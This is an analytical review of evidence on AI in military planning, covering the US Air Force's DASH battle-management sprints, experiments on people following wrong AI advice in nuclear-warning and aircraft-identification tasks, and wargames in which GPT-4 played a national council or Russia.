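Saving a team's plan before and after each consultation with the model would also let researchers see which good suggestions the team rejected and which errors it adopted. Scale AI, a vendor, concedes in its paper that there is "too little comparative evidence" and rightly asks for trials that compare staffs with and without AI in every major wargame that uses it. The US Air Force has held its own planning trials, in which battle managers worked under time pressure with AI tools.

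## Battle managers against the clock with AI tools

The Air Force calls these trials DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In a September 2025 trial, the best AI tool produced workable plans 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people without AI. The Air Force deserves credit for measuring how people do without AI, which the military colleges mostly had not done. But neither figure measures how well people plan with the tool's help.

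### One decision at a time

An air battle manager follows an operation on a screen and works out which aircraft, ships or other forces should deal with each target or emergency. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* describes the Air Force model behind DASH, which splits command and control into 52 separate decisions. Thirteen belong to battle management, and each feeds into the next. The sprints of 2025 covered three of them:

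| Sprint | Decision | Who built the tools | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | What can and should we do about this object, such as an enemy unit or a crew that needs rescue? | Four companies and an Air Force team | American and Canadian |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which available weapon system suits this target best? | Six companies and an Air Force team | American |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | What is the whole plan, including routes, timing and support? | Six companies and an Air Force team | American, Canadian and British |

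A sprint usually runs for two weeks at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. The developers watch battle managers work without AI, then write a tool and revise it as the operators try it. In DASH 2, they tested their code in 45-minute simulated operations. One problem might require a weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft and a data link between them. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), a battle manager said that finding a match took about ten minutes without AI and that many requests arrived at once.

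The Air Force judged plans by whether they were "viable and tactically valid", but its published accounts don't define these terms. On an ordinary reading, a plan that leaves aircraft without enough fuel to return is not viable, while one that sends them past a working air defence battery may be viable but not tactically valid. The accounts also leave out who the judges were, whether they knew which plans came from software, and whether anyone played the plans out against an opponent. Judges who knew could have rated the software's plans too generously or too harshly.

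### What the Air Force claimed for DASH 1 and DASH 2

In DASH 1, battle managers played one combat scenario without AI and then a similar one with the new tools. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that people with the tools made decisions seven times faster on average. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". Henley works in Air Force public affairs, and the colonel she quotes called this an initial analysis.

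Only the sevenfold figure describes people using the tools, while the others describe the software's own output. The two kinds of figure are easy to confuse. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the tools doubled the number of problems that *people* could address, which may be true but isn't the claim in the Air Force release.

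The operators also worked without AI first every time, so part of the gain could come from practice, as in the European Leadership Network's workshop. Another run without AI at the end of the sprint would show how much practice contributed.

The published speed-ups for DASH 2 vary widely. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team that leads the sprints, said the software made recommendations 16 times faster than people. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude of the Space Force said it produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. Those figures make the software 120 times faster at producing a set of options. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that it was 400 times faster per option.

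None of these figures includes the time a person needs to check the options, so a commander would learn more from how long a crew takes to give a *good* order. Speed helps most when people use the saved time well. Col. Ryan Bell's Army brigade decided not to develop courses of action with AI, but still used it to send its battalions early notice of a mission in under half an hour. Bell told Breaking Defense that faster analysis and orders left more time for wargaming.

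The claims about quality in DASH 2 seem to conflict too. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's, but the general told reporters that some of its plans would not have worked. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Later press coverage attributes these subtle errors to other recent Air Force tests, but the description fits DASH 2, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

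Both statements can be true, because a tool with the same error rate as people makes far more errors if it produces far more plans. Two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 options for about 20 problems in one hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% of one tool's 6,000 options were valid, as the Air Force reports for one company's tool, 1,800 would be invalid. An operator who spent ten seconds on each option would need almost 17 hours to check all 6,000.

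The tools ranked their options, and an operator would look mainly at the top few. The share of top-ranked options that were valid would therefore be much more useful than the share of all options, but the Air Force has not published it. The Air Force said that one change to the algorithm would have raised the 70% figure to more than 90%. It made this estimate after seeing the errors, and only testing on new problems could show whether the change works in general.

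### The 97% tool and the 48% people

DASH 3 required complete plans for problems that included an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a Navy ship that was drifting without power. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the tools produced plans in under a minute and were up to 90% faster than traditional methods. Of the best tool's plans, 97% were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met that standard.

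Henley doesn't say how many plans these percentages are based on, but a gap this wide would be hard to attribute to chance unless there were very few. The bigger problem is what the Air Force compared, and Ohlund was open about this in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

The organisers gave the operators one hour for problems outside their normal training. Most of the operators knew Air Force air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators were used to classified networks with real performance data, but for these problems they had unclassified approximations.

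The people and the tools got the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The people often forgot or misremembered it under pressure, and the best tools did not. That is a real advantage, but a good search function might provide much of it. The Air Force could test this by giving some operators a searchable version of the briefing and no AI. Another fair comparison would be a crew that includes an electronic warfare specialist, since a real headquarters might have one.

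The company with the 97% tool had also put a lot of human work into the briefing. According to Ohlund, it had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The planning time of under a minute presumably excludes this work. In a war, the data would keep changing and someone would have to keep preparing it. Part of the 97% may therefore reflect the preparation, and the other tools might have done better with the same prepared data.

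The Air Force also compared the best of six company tools with people in general. Picking a winner inflates its score even if all the tools are equally good. If six tools each produced valid plans 85% of the time and judges scored 30 plans from each, the top tool would score about 93% on average by luck alone. A retest on new problems would probably lower the 97%, though not necessarily by much.

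The Air Force should publish the results of the other five tools, and of the one its own team built. Those results would help show whether AI planning tools generally outperformed these operators, as they did if all scored above 90%, or whether only one well-prepared product did, as is the case if most scored near 50%. Breaking Defense reports only that "at least one" tool made fewer errors than people, which is compatible with either. The best human crew's scores would also help, because a fair comparison matches the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew.

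DASH 3 may have been easier than a real operation because its simulation could not fully include weather. People added weather effects by hand, such as a closed airfield or a delay. These examples would not show whether a tool still chose infrared weapons under heavy cloud, the error the general described after DASH 2. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output) in DASH 3, but a plan can be wrong without containing anything invented.

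The results are good evidence that a well-prepared tool can beat overloaded operators on unfamiliar problems, and a war would produce many of those. They are weak evidence that such a tool would beat experienced planners at their usual work. Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use or could replace human planners.

### People using the tool

The performance of a tool alone, of people alone and of people using the tool are three separate quantities. The Air Force has published some figures for each, but never the validity of all three for the same problems:

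| Sprint | Tool alone | People alone | People using the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Errors on par with people's | No figures | Decisions seven times faster, no validity figure |
| DASH 2 | Under ten seconds, about 70% valid for one tool | 16 minutes for three options | No figures |
| DASH 3 | Under a minute, 97% valid for the best tool | About 19 minutes, 48% valid | No figures |

The Department of War reports that the final demonstrations of DASH 2 compared people with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality, so the data for the missing column may exist.

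The U.S. Air Force's solicitation for DASH asks companies for software that "machine-assists/automates" these decisions, but Air Force officials promise that people will make the final decisions. Because what those people do with the software's plans can make the result better or worse, measuring how well the tool works alone is not enough.

Suppose a tool produces 100 plans, of which 97 are good. If the operators accept everything, they get 97 good plans, but the three bad ones go through and the human check has achieved nothing. Now suppose they can't recognise the bad plans but feel they ought to use their judgement, so they replace one plan in ten at random with their own. If 48% of their own plans are good, they keep about 87 of the tool's good plans and add about 5 of their own, for a total of about 92.

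More generally, let $t$ be the share of the tool's plans that are good, $h$ the share of the operators' own plans that are good, $r$ the share of good plans they wrongly reject and $c$ the share of bad plans they catch. If they replace every plan they reject with one of their own, the team's share of good plans is

$$V = t(1-r) + \big(tr + (1-t)c\big)h$$

The table uses this formula with $h = 0.48$. All the other figures are invented, apart from the tools' 97% and 70%.

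| Operators | Good plans rejected | Bad plans caught | Team with a 97% tool | Team with a 70% tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0% | 0% | 97% | 70% |
| Reject at random | 10% | 10% | 92% | 68% |
| Catch most errors but are too suspicious | 10% | 90% | 93% | 79% |
| Catch most errors and seldom reject good plans | 1% | 90% | 98% | 83% |

The suspicious operators improve the results of the 70% tool but worsen those of the 97% tool. Whether their check helps depends on the tool's accuracy on the problems they face, which may be very different from its accuracy in a test.

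This counts every bad plan equally. If one of the three bad plans would send crews into an air defence trap, catching it could be worth losing several good ones. Operators can also repair a rejected plan or ask the tool for another. If the suspicious operators in the table asked the 97% tool for a new plan whenever they rejected one, instead of writing their own, more than 99% of their final plans would be good. A team can therefore do better than its tool, but only if its members can recognise a bad plan.

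DASH 3 probably made this harder by giving operators problems outside their specialties, where, like the Marine students, they would struggle to notice a tool's mistakes. A staff sergeant in DASH 2 said he lacked the training to fully use other services' systems. Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's battle management programmes, favours restricting AI to narrow uses at first. Operators can check the results in those cases, he explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, because they still have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like.

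The most detailed comment on using the tools in DASH 3 comes from Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first. She called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions", a good foundation to build on, and said this had increased her trust. Encouragingly, she saw the plans as unfinished. But a team that starts from a machine's draft can stick too closely to it, and more trust is an improvement only if the tool is reliable enough to justify it. To check that, the organisers would have to record which bad plans the operators accepted.

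### Linking the tools in 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force combined the three decisions in one experiment, called MASH. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley (2026) describes how software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between different companies' tools. One tool suggested what to do about a target, a second ranked the systems that could do it, and a third added the support needed for a full plan. Members of the Space Force worked alongside the Air Force battle managers.

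Errors can accumulate when tools are linked, so a high score on one decision doesn't measure the accuracy of the whole process. If each of three tools is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right $0.97^3$, or about 91%, of the time. With a tool for each of the 13 battle management decisions, that falls to about 67%. Real errors may not be independent, and a later tool or an operator might catch an earlier mistake.

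Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier one task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they completed five or six, though the team had also had a week to practise. He called the tool's options accurate, but the Air Force released no validity figures. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said the analysis was still under way and early trends pointed to much faster decisions.

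The operators saw the same interface whichever company's software was running. This makes the tools easier to use, but an operator who has learned that one of them handles weather badly may not know when she is using it. The shared interface is also useful for experiments, because the Air Force could switch tools between runs without telling the operators, or mix a few unworkable plans in with the good ones and count how many the operators accept.

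The Air Force held another DASH sprint in July 2026. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that software measured the crew's work in real time, with and without the companies' tools, but she gives no results. Ohlund says the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. These would be more realistic but harder to score, because experts may disagree about whether a plan is valid. At least two judges should score each plan separately, without knowing who or what wrote it, and the Air Force should publish how often the judges agree.

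## Two experiments that give people wrong AI advice

Two experiments counted how often people followed AI advice that the experimenters knew to be wrong, which none of the exercises described so far did. Participants worked alone on short tasks, so neither experiment is a wargame, but both come closer than any of the exercises to measuring overreliance.

### Why researchers plant errors

Researchers who plant an error know when it appears and what the right answer was. But some people who follow the wrong advice would have made the same mistake without it, so counting all of them overstates the advice's effect. Suppose 20 in 100 people order a strike after a false alarm, but 15 in 100 order one without hearing any alarm. The alarm then accounts for only about 5 of the 20. To account for this, one of the two experiments included a group that got no advice, and the other asked each person for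 an answer before the advice arrived.

Planting errors usually makes the advice much worse than a real system's. Participants who notice the errors may start to distrust all of the advice.

### A false warning of a North Korean attack

In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao Burga summarises an experiment from his unpublished undergraduate thesis at Brown University. He studied behavioural decision sciences there, according to *Tao Burga*, his staff profile at IAPS, an AI policy think tank.

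The experiment imitates a real false alarm. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recounts how a Soviet early warning system reported in September 1983 that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought it unlikely that the Americans would launch only five. He also knew that the system was new and relatively untested. Burga gave participants a similar warning that the other evidence didn't support, and varied how much reason they had to trust the system.

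Each of the 113 participants read about five crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis had 25 early warning indicators. Some were reassuring ("no abnormalities") and others alarming, such as a sudden near-silence in communications that might precede an attack. Participants had 105 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

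One group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment that Burga had manipulated, which they believed came from a language model trained on military data. For one of these groups, the AI's assessments of the first four crises were all reasonable. For the other, it once wrongly reported a very high risk in a calm situation. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look very threatening, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a strike.

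| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 of 34 | 8.8% |
| AI with a flawless record | 11 of 35 | 31.4% |
| AI with one earlier failure | 4 of 44 | 9.1% |

The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages in Burga's summary. No other group sizes add up to 113 and give all three rates. The counts also reproduce his p-value of 0.967 for the difference between the first and last groups.

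The AI with a flawless record raised the launch rate by 22.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for this increase is roughly

$$0.226 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.314\times0.686}{35}+\frac{0.088\times0.912}{34}} \approx 0.226 \pm 0.181$$

or from about 5 to 41 points. Burga describes the increase as more than threefold, but these data are compatible with anything from a 10% increase to a twelvefold one. If just two of the 11 people who launched had held back, the difference would no longer be statistically significant on a standard chi-square test. The experiment is decent evidence that the AI persuaded some people to launch, but says little about how many it would persuade in a larger group.

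Burga's data also suggest that the AI could have persuaded participants by changing their estimates of the risk. A participant's own estimate predicted the launch decision well, and people tended to launch once it passed about 61%. The AI's estimate was 67%, so participants who adopted it could have ordered a strike without changing their views on when a strike is justified. But the AI also explicitly recommended a strike, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the estimate from that of the recommendation. Adding a group that saw only the estimate would help separate them. The distinction matters because a government could build a system that estimates risk but never recommends an attack.

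Some people with an AI adviser may have followed it because they had no time to read everything else. They had more to read than people without one, in the same 105 seconds, and even without the AI's assessment they would have had only about four seconds per indicator. Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, though, because the group whose AI had failed earlier had just as much to read and rarely launched.

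A more serious gap, which Burga acknowledges, is that no group received the same warning from a human analyst. People might have believed an analyst with a flawless record just as readily. In that case, the experiment would show that people trust advisers who have been right before, which is not specific to AI.

Most of the participants were also unlike the people who would handle a real warning. Their average age was 27, and 68% reported no significant relevant expertise. Only 9%, about ten people, had a military affiliation, and 7% knew much about nuclear security. Burga points out that real decision-makers might be more careful because so much is at stake, or more reliant on the AI because of stress and months of good experience with it. Both effects seem plausible, and 113 people taking a survey can't show which is larger.

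### What one earlier failure changed

The launch rate was 22 points lower among people who had seen the AI fail once (95% interval about 5 to 40 points). This is the most useful result in the thesis, because a simulated failure is easy to add to training. It also supports the War College proposal to let planners see models fail before they depend on them.

Burga says the failure "inoculated" participants against automation bias, which is a bit too strong. The group that had seen a failure launched about as often as the group without an AI, but the interval for the difference in launch rates runs from about 13 points lower to 13 points higher. The AI could therefore still have persuaded some people in that group.

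The earlier failure was also very similar to the one in the test. Both times the AI raised a false alarm in a fairly calm situation, and participants saw the second within minutes of the first. They may have learned only that this AI exaggerates danger. An operator who has seen a system raise a false alarm might still trust it too much when it reports that all is quiet.

People who have seen the AI fail may also reject good advice, and the fifth crisis couldn't show this because the AI's advice was wrong. Burga could test it by adding a crisis in which the AI correctly spots a danger that is hard to see in the indicators. His existing data might also help, because he randomised the order of the first four crises, so some participants saw the failure early and then received several reasonable assessments. If they gave those assessments much less weight than the other AI group did, the failure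 had made them too suspicious.

Both AI groups had very little evidence about the adviser's accuracy. An AI that is right only 65% of the time would get four crises in a row right about 18% of the time ($0.65^4$). An AI that is right 90% of the time would fail exactly once in four about 29% of the time. The participants with the AI that made no errors therefore had less reason to trust it than its record suggested, and one failure did not prove that the system was bad. A training course would need many more examples to teach people how much to trust a particular tool.

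Burga also gave the crises to the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times per condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from the flawless AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. These models are old, and ten runs is very few. But in five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5's explanation described the indicators as alarming and never mentioned the advice. People may also misreport what swayed them, so organisers shouldn't rely only on a debrief to find out whether an AI influenced a decision.

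### Friend or enemy?

In the other experiment, participants made a smaller decision many more times. They had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. Militaries face the same problem, and Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths.

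Horowitz and Kahn ran the test in 2022 with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants learned to recognise aircraft by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They had five untimed practice trials and found out after each one whether they were right.

Participants then completed ten timed trials. In each, they saw an aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds, with some of its features partly or completely hidden, and gave a first answer. In about one trial in nine, they received no advice and could not change their answer. In the others, they received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which the survey described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. They also saw a reminder of their first answer and could keep it or change it.

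The advice was right half the time, however well tested the adviser was said to be. With only two possible answers, always following the advice would have been no more accurate than tossing a coin.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how people's background in AI affected their use of its advice. They combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

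The curve doesn't show who relied on AI too much, since changing an answer can correct a mistake as well as create one. If people in the middle changed more answers because they accepted more corrections, they were using the advice better.

A result in the appendix is more informative. It covers only people who did badly during practice, and only the cases in which AI advice led them to correct a wrong answer or abandon a right one. The share of these changes that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as people's background in AI increased. This suggests that, at least among people who are bad at the task, some who know more about AI are better at telling when to listen to it.

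Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. Some may not have understood the task, and others may not have tried. A person who is guessing loses little by accepting someone else's answer, so it is hard to call this automation bias. People with no correct practice answers changed their answer after AI advice over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people with a perfect score. This difference makes sense because people who could do the task needed less help.

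### How the denominator changes the reliance rate

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 participants from the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias on the five easier trials, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

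By one published count, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. A published statistical model instead gives 18.2% for the public (95% interval 15.0–21.3%) and 8.3% for the cadets (4.4–12.1%). The two sets of figures cover essentially the same mistakes but have different denominators.

The lower figures come from dividing by 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets. Those numbers are close to the expected number of all easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong. For the public, 702 people had five easier trials each, and four in nine trials included AI advice, which gives 1,560. The same calculation gives about 524 for the cadets. But a person can't follow wrong advice when the advice is right, so half of these trials shouldn't count. The model uses only trials with wrong advice, so its rates are about twice as high.

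Even the model's rates include people who had no opportunity to be misled because their first answer was already wrong. For example, a cadet might wrongly identify a friendly aircraft as an enemy before the AI makes the same mistake. If she keeps her answer, the researchers record that she did not switch to the wrong advice, even though she already agreed with it.

The published results don't include a count of those people, but we can make a rough guess from practice accuracy, which was 52% for the public and 77% for the cadets.

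| Same mistakes, divided by | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with AI advice | 143 of 1,592 (9%) | 20 of 516 (4%) |
| Trials with wrong AI advice | 143 of about 796 (18%) | 20 of about 258 (8%) |
| Trials in which wrong AI advice contradicted a right first answer | 143 of about 414 (35%) | 20 of about 199 (10%) |

The figures in the last row could be quite inaccurate, because time pressure may have made people's first answers worse than their practice answers, or the practice may have made them better. That row still comes closest to what a commander would want to know, which is how often an operator with the right answer will abandon it because of a machine's advice. For the public, that could be about one time in three rather than one in eleven.

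The cadets did better by every one of these measures, but the evidence is weaker than the simple comparison suggests. That comparison gives a p-value below 0.001, but it treats every trial as independent. Each person contributed several trials, and someone who is misled once may be more likely to be misled again. When the statistical model allows for this, the difference is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. The difference also depends on only 20 mistakes by cadets. Each cadet received, on average, only about one piece of wrong AI advice in the easier trials, so the test can't identify which cadets relied on AI too much.

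### People who already agreed with the AI

Kahn and colleagues also report high rates of algorithm aversion, 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the cadets. They conclude that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, and that West Point's training had not reduced aversion. These conclusions are probably mistaken, because the figures seem to include people who agreed with the AI from the start.

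Kahn and colleagues count a participant as following the advice only if she changes her answer to match it. If a cadet correctly identifies an enemy aircraft and keeps her answer after the AI agrees, they count her as rejecting correct advice and as averse to algorithms.

The published counts suggest that the researchers did apply the rule this way. They include 718 cases of aversion among the public, but the AI was right in only about 796 of the public's easier trials, so people were counted as rejecting right advice in about 90% of them. If people had really disagreed with the AI in all 718 cases, at least 90% of their first answers in those trials would have been wrong. That is far worse than chance, and hard to believe for a group that got 52% right in practice. The cadets' count has the same problem, with 229 cases of aversion in about 258 trials with right advice.

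A better measure would include only people whose first answer was wrong and who then received right advice. Judging again by practice accuracy, about 414 of the public's 796 first answers were already right. In the remaining 382 cases, people rejected the right advice 304 times, or about 80%. The same calculation for the cadets gives about 30 out of 59, or 51%. By these estimates, the cadets were much less averse to good advice than the public, whereas Kahn and colleagues found no difference.

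That result is too fragile to believe without better data. If both groups had instead got 65% of their first answers right, the rates would be about 72% for the public and 68% for the cadets, hardly a difference. The researchers could settle this by publishing how many people had each combination of first answer, advice and final answer. They must have recorded all three, since the survey supplied the advice and collected both answers.

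Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. But that caveat doesn't cover people who already agree with the AI, because they have nothing to distrust. Even someone who rejects a correction may not be showing algorithm aversion in the usual sense, since the advice was no better than a coin toss and a cadet who could identify three aircraft in four would have done best to ignore it.

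Participants couldn't know this. They were told only whether the adviser had been extensively tested. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still being tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues call the cadets' response better calibrated trust. It was reasonable, but it couldn't make them more accurate in this experiment because the description was unrelated to how often the adviser was right.

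Kahn and colleagues included a human adviser, which Burga did not. The cadets changed their answers after AI advice in 6.5% of cases and after human advice in 6.1%. Members of the public did so in 12.1% and 11.1% of cases. Neither difference was statistically significant. The summary tables give overall rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, about twice as high as those in the text, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. People who accepted wrong advice from the AI might therefore have accepted it from a human analyst. If so, training operators to check advice from any source would make more sense than warning them only about AI.

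### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training made the cadets less prone to automation bias, though they say they can't prove it. Cadets study military technology and decision-making, and the academy teaches all of them to work with AI. The cadets were also more cautious about AI than the public. On balance, the public agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the cadets disagreed.

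The cadets differed from the comparison group in a lot of other ways, however:

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the test | 2022 | 2025 |
| Country | Nine countries | United States |
| Men | 43% | 72% |
| Science or engineering education | 36% | 59% |
| Correct in practice | 52% | 77% |

Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little, because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology and the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. The first point is right about the recognition task, but it doesn't cover how people respond to the AI's advice, since a person in 2025 was far more likely to have seen a chatbot give a confident wrong answer than a person three years earlier. The researchers themselves say that greater exposure to AI tools since 2022 undoubtedly explains some of the cadets' higher scores for AI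 background.

That background doesn't seem to explain why the cadets made fewer mistakes, though. Their advantage remains after the model adjusts for AI background, trust in AI, practice accuracy, age and sex, and AI background itself has no detectable effect. The cadets' training could still have protected them by teaching them something that the index doesn't measure.

Skill at the task seems a more likely explanation. The cadets were much better at recognising aircraft in the practice trials, and people who know the answer have less reason to take someone else's. The model adjusts for practice accuracy, but with only five trials, luck alone would produce most of the variation in scores within each group. The adjustment therefore probably removes only a small part of the real difference in skill.

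Effort may matter too. The cadets volunteered from a compulsory course and received a little course credit. Of the 529 invited, 45% completed the survey, and they may have been the more conscientious ones. The public got barely half the practice trials right even with no time limit, which suggests that many people weren't looking carefully. A careless participant who changes her answer when prompted would look just like someone who trusts AI too much.

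A fairer test of training would compare similar people in the same month. For example, the researchers could give the task to several hundred new cadets, randomly assign half of them to a course on AI errors, and retest everyone a few weeks later. Giving the same test to students at another American university would help show whether cadets differ from their peers before any training. The existing study shows that these cadets made fewer mistakes than this group of young people, but not that West Point was the reason.

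### What a wargame would add

In the aircraft test, participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice. This is close to what the War College authors recommend for planners, and it may have made people less likely to follow the advice. In Burga's experiment, the AI's assessment was part of the information people used to decide, as it often would be in a command post. The two tasks differ too much to tell how much the order mattered, but an experimenter could vary the order within either one.

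Neither experiment shows what a team would do. If each of five advisers independently had a 31.4% chance of favouring a strike after the AI's false warning, a majority would favour it about 18% of the time, and all five would 0.3% of the time. At least one would favour it 85% of the time, and if that person is the president or very persuasive, the others' views may not affect the decision. A wargame with real discussion could show whether colleagues catch the error or persuade one another to accept it.

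The participants also never faced the consequences of their decisions. Burga's participants learned whether North Korea had attacked, but a mistaken strike in one crisis had no effect on the next. In the aircraft test, each decision was just followed by another aircraft. In a wargame, a team that shot down a friendly aircraft would have to deal with an angry ally on the next turn, perhaps while still using the same AI. The team might check the AI's next warning more carefully, or become so afraid of another mistake that it ignores a real attack.

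Neither experiment had an opponent. An enemy who knew that one false alarm makes people stop trusting a warning system could cause a few before attacking. Training operators to doubt the system after a failure would make this trick more effective, unless the training also taught them to recognise a real warning.

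## Games in which AI takes a player's seat

Having a language model play a leader in a wargame costs far less than bringing in an official. George Mason University has tried this in two games that also had human players. In 2023 a model did the same job as a group of former officials, and in 2025 a model played Russia against NATO officers.

### A human council and an AI council

The university's National Security Institute ran the earlier game in December 2023, using an adapted version of Stanford's Taiwan crisis. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes two councils of deputy cabinet officials that faced the crisis at the same time. Nine people played one council, and OpenAI's GPT-4 played all nine members of the other. GPT-4 had only the members' job titles to work from, and it also wrote that council's joint recommendations. Both councils got the same briefing and injects.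 Institute staff played China and responded to each council separately.

| Turn | China's pressure | Human council | AI council |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ships surround a disabled US destroyer | Reach the destroyer, using lethal force if nothing less works | Use force only if directly threatened, and open talks |
| 2 | China blocks trade routes, jams signals and attacks Taiwan's networks | Threaten to escort merchant ships, and stop the jamming with a covert cyber operation | Strengthen cyber defences, sanction some commanders and step up diplomacy |
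| 3 | China stops electronics exports and masses troops near Kinmen and Matsu, two small Taiwanese island groups, and an unattributed attack disables a US satellite | Impose massive sanctions, start escorts if the blockade continues, and promise to defend Taiwan's main island but not the small ones | Prepare a rapid response near the small islands, condemn China and look for other suppliers |

China backed down when it faced the human council, but it seized Kinmen and Matsu when it faced the AI council, and kept up its blockade to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan.

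Jaffer and Jones conclude that the human council's aggressive signals made China back down, while the AI council's caution encouraged it to attack. The China team did say in the debrief that it thought the human council was more willing to use force. Yet the AI council, not the human one, prepared to defend the islands China took, though apparently too late to change the China team's mind.

However, the China team heard some of the human council's discussions, so it could judge the people's resolve from how they talked, but it had only written output from GPT-4. Jaffer and Jones point out that the China players were Americans.

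Chance could also explain the different endings. If the China team had been 50% likely to attack each council, the two games would have ended differently half the time, and China would have attacked only the AI council a quarter of the time.

A single playthrough can show that something is possible, but not how often it would happen. In the first turn, for example, GPT-4 ranked the goals of only four of its nine deputies, which shows that it could leave a crisis team without answers the team had asked for. When something happens in the only game played, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The organisers also chose not to repeat unanswered questions, to keep the game realistic, though a real staff would probably ask again.

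GPT-4 also suggested things the human players had missed, including evacuation plans and a campaign against Chinese propaganda. The players said afterwards that they would probably have considered such ideas and would often have adopted them. This is encouraging but hypothetical, because they had no AI adviser during the game. Jaffer and Jones propose a better test, in which two human councils play and only one has an AI adviser.

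### NATO officers against an AI Russia

In November 2025, the institute had 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries play against ChatGPT 4.0. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near the Arctic islands of Svalbard (Wolfe, *Playing the Adversary*, 2026). The players had 30 minutes per turn to agree on an alliance response by majority, though countries could also act alone.

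The institute prompted the model to give different weights to Russian institutions, with the most going to Putin's regime. The prompt also included a penalty for escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. A gamemaster checked the model's moves only for obvious errors.

When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the way and protested to the UN Security Council. It also banned Arctic oil exports, released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. Some players wanted to keep applying pressure, while others worried about losing the public argument.

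Wolfe concludes that AI can play an adversary well enough to put real pressure on human players. That seems fair, because the model gave them specific problems to disagree about. But it doesn't follow that Russia would behave this way. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia recognised many of the tactics, but reviewers found the model too logical and measured. For instance, it never made a nuclear threat, which Wolfe attributes partly to the organisers' escalation penalty.

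The model also made factual errors. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland. It declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" under a 1974 convention on safety at sea, and the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for such zones.

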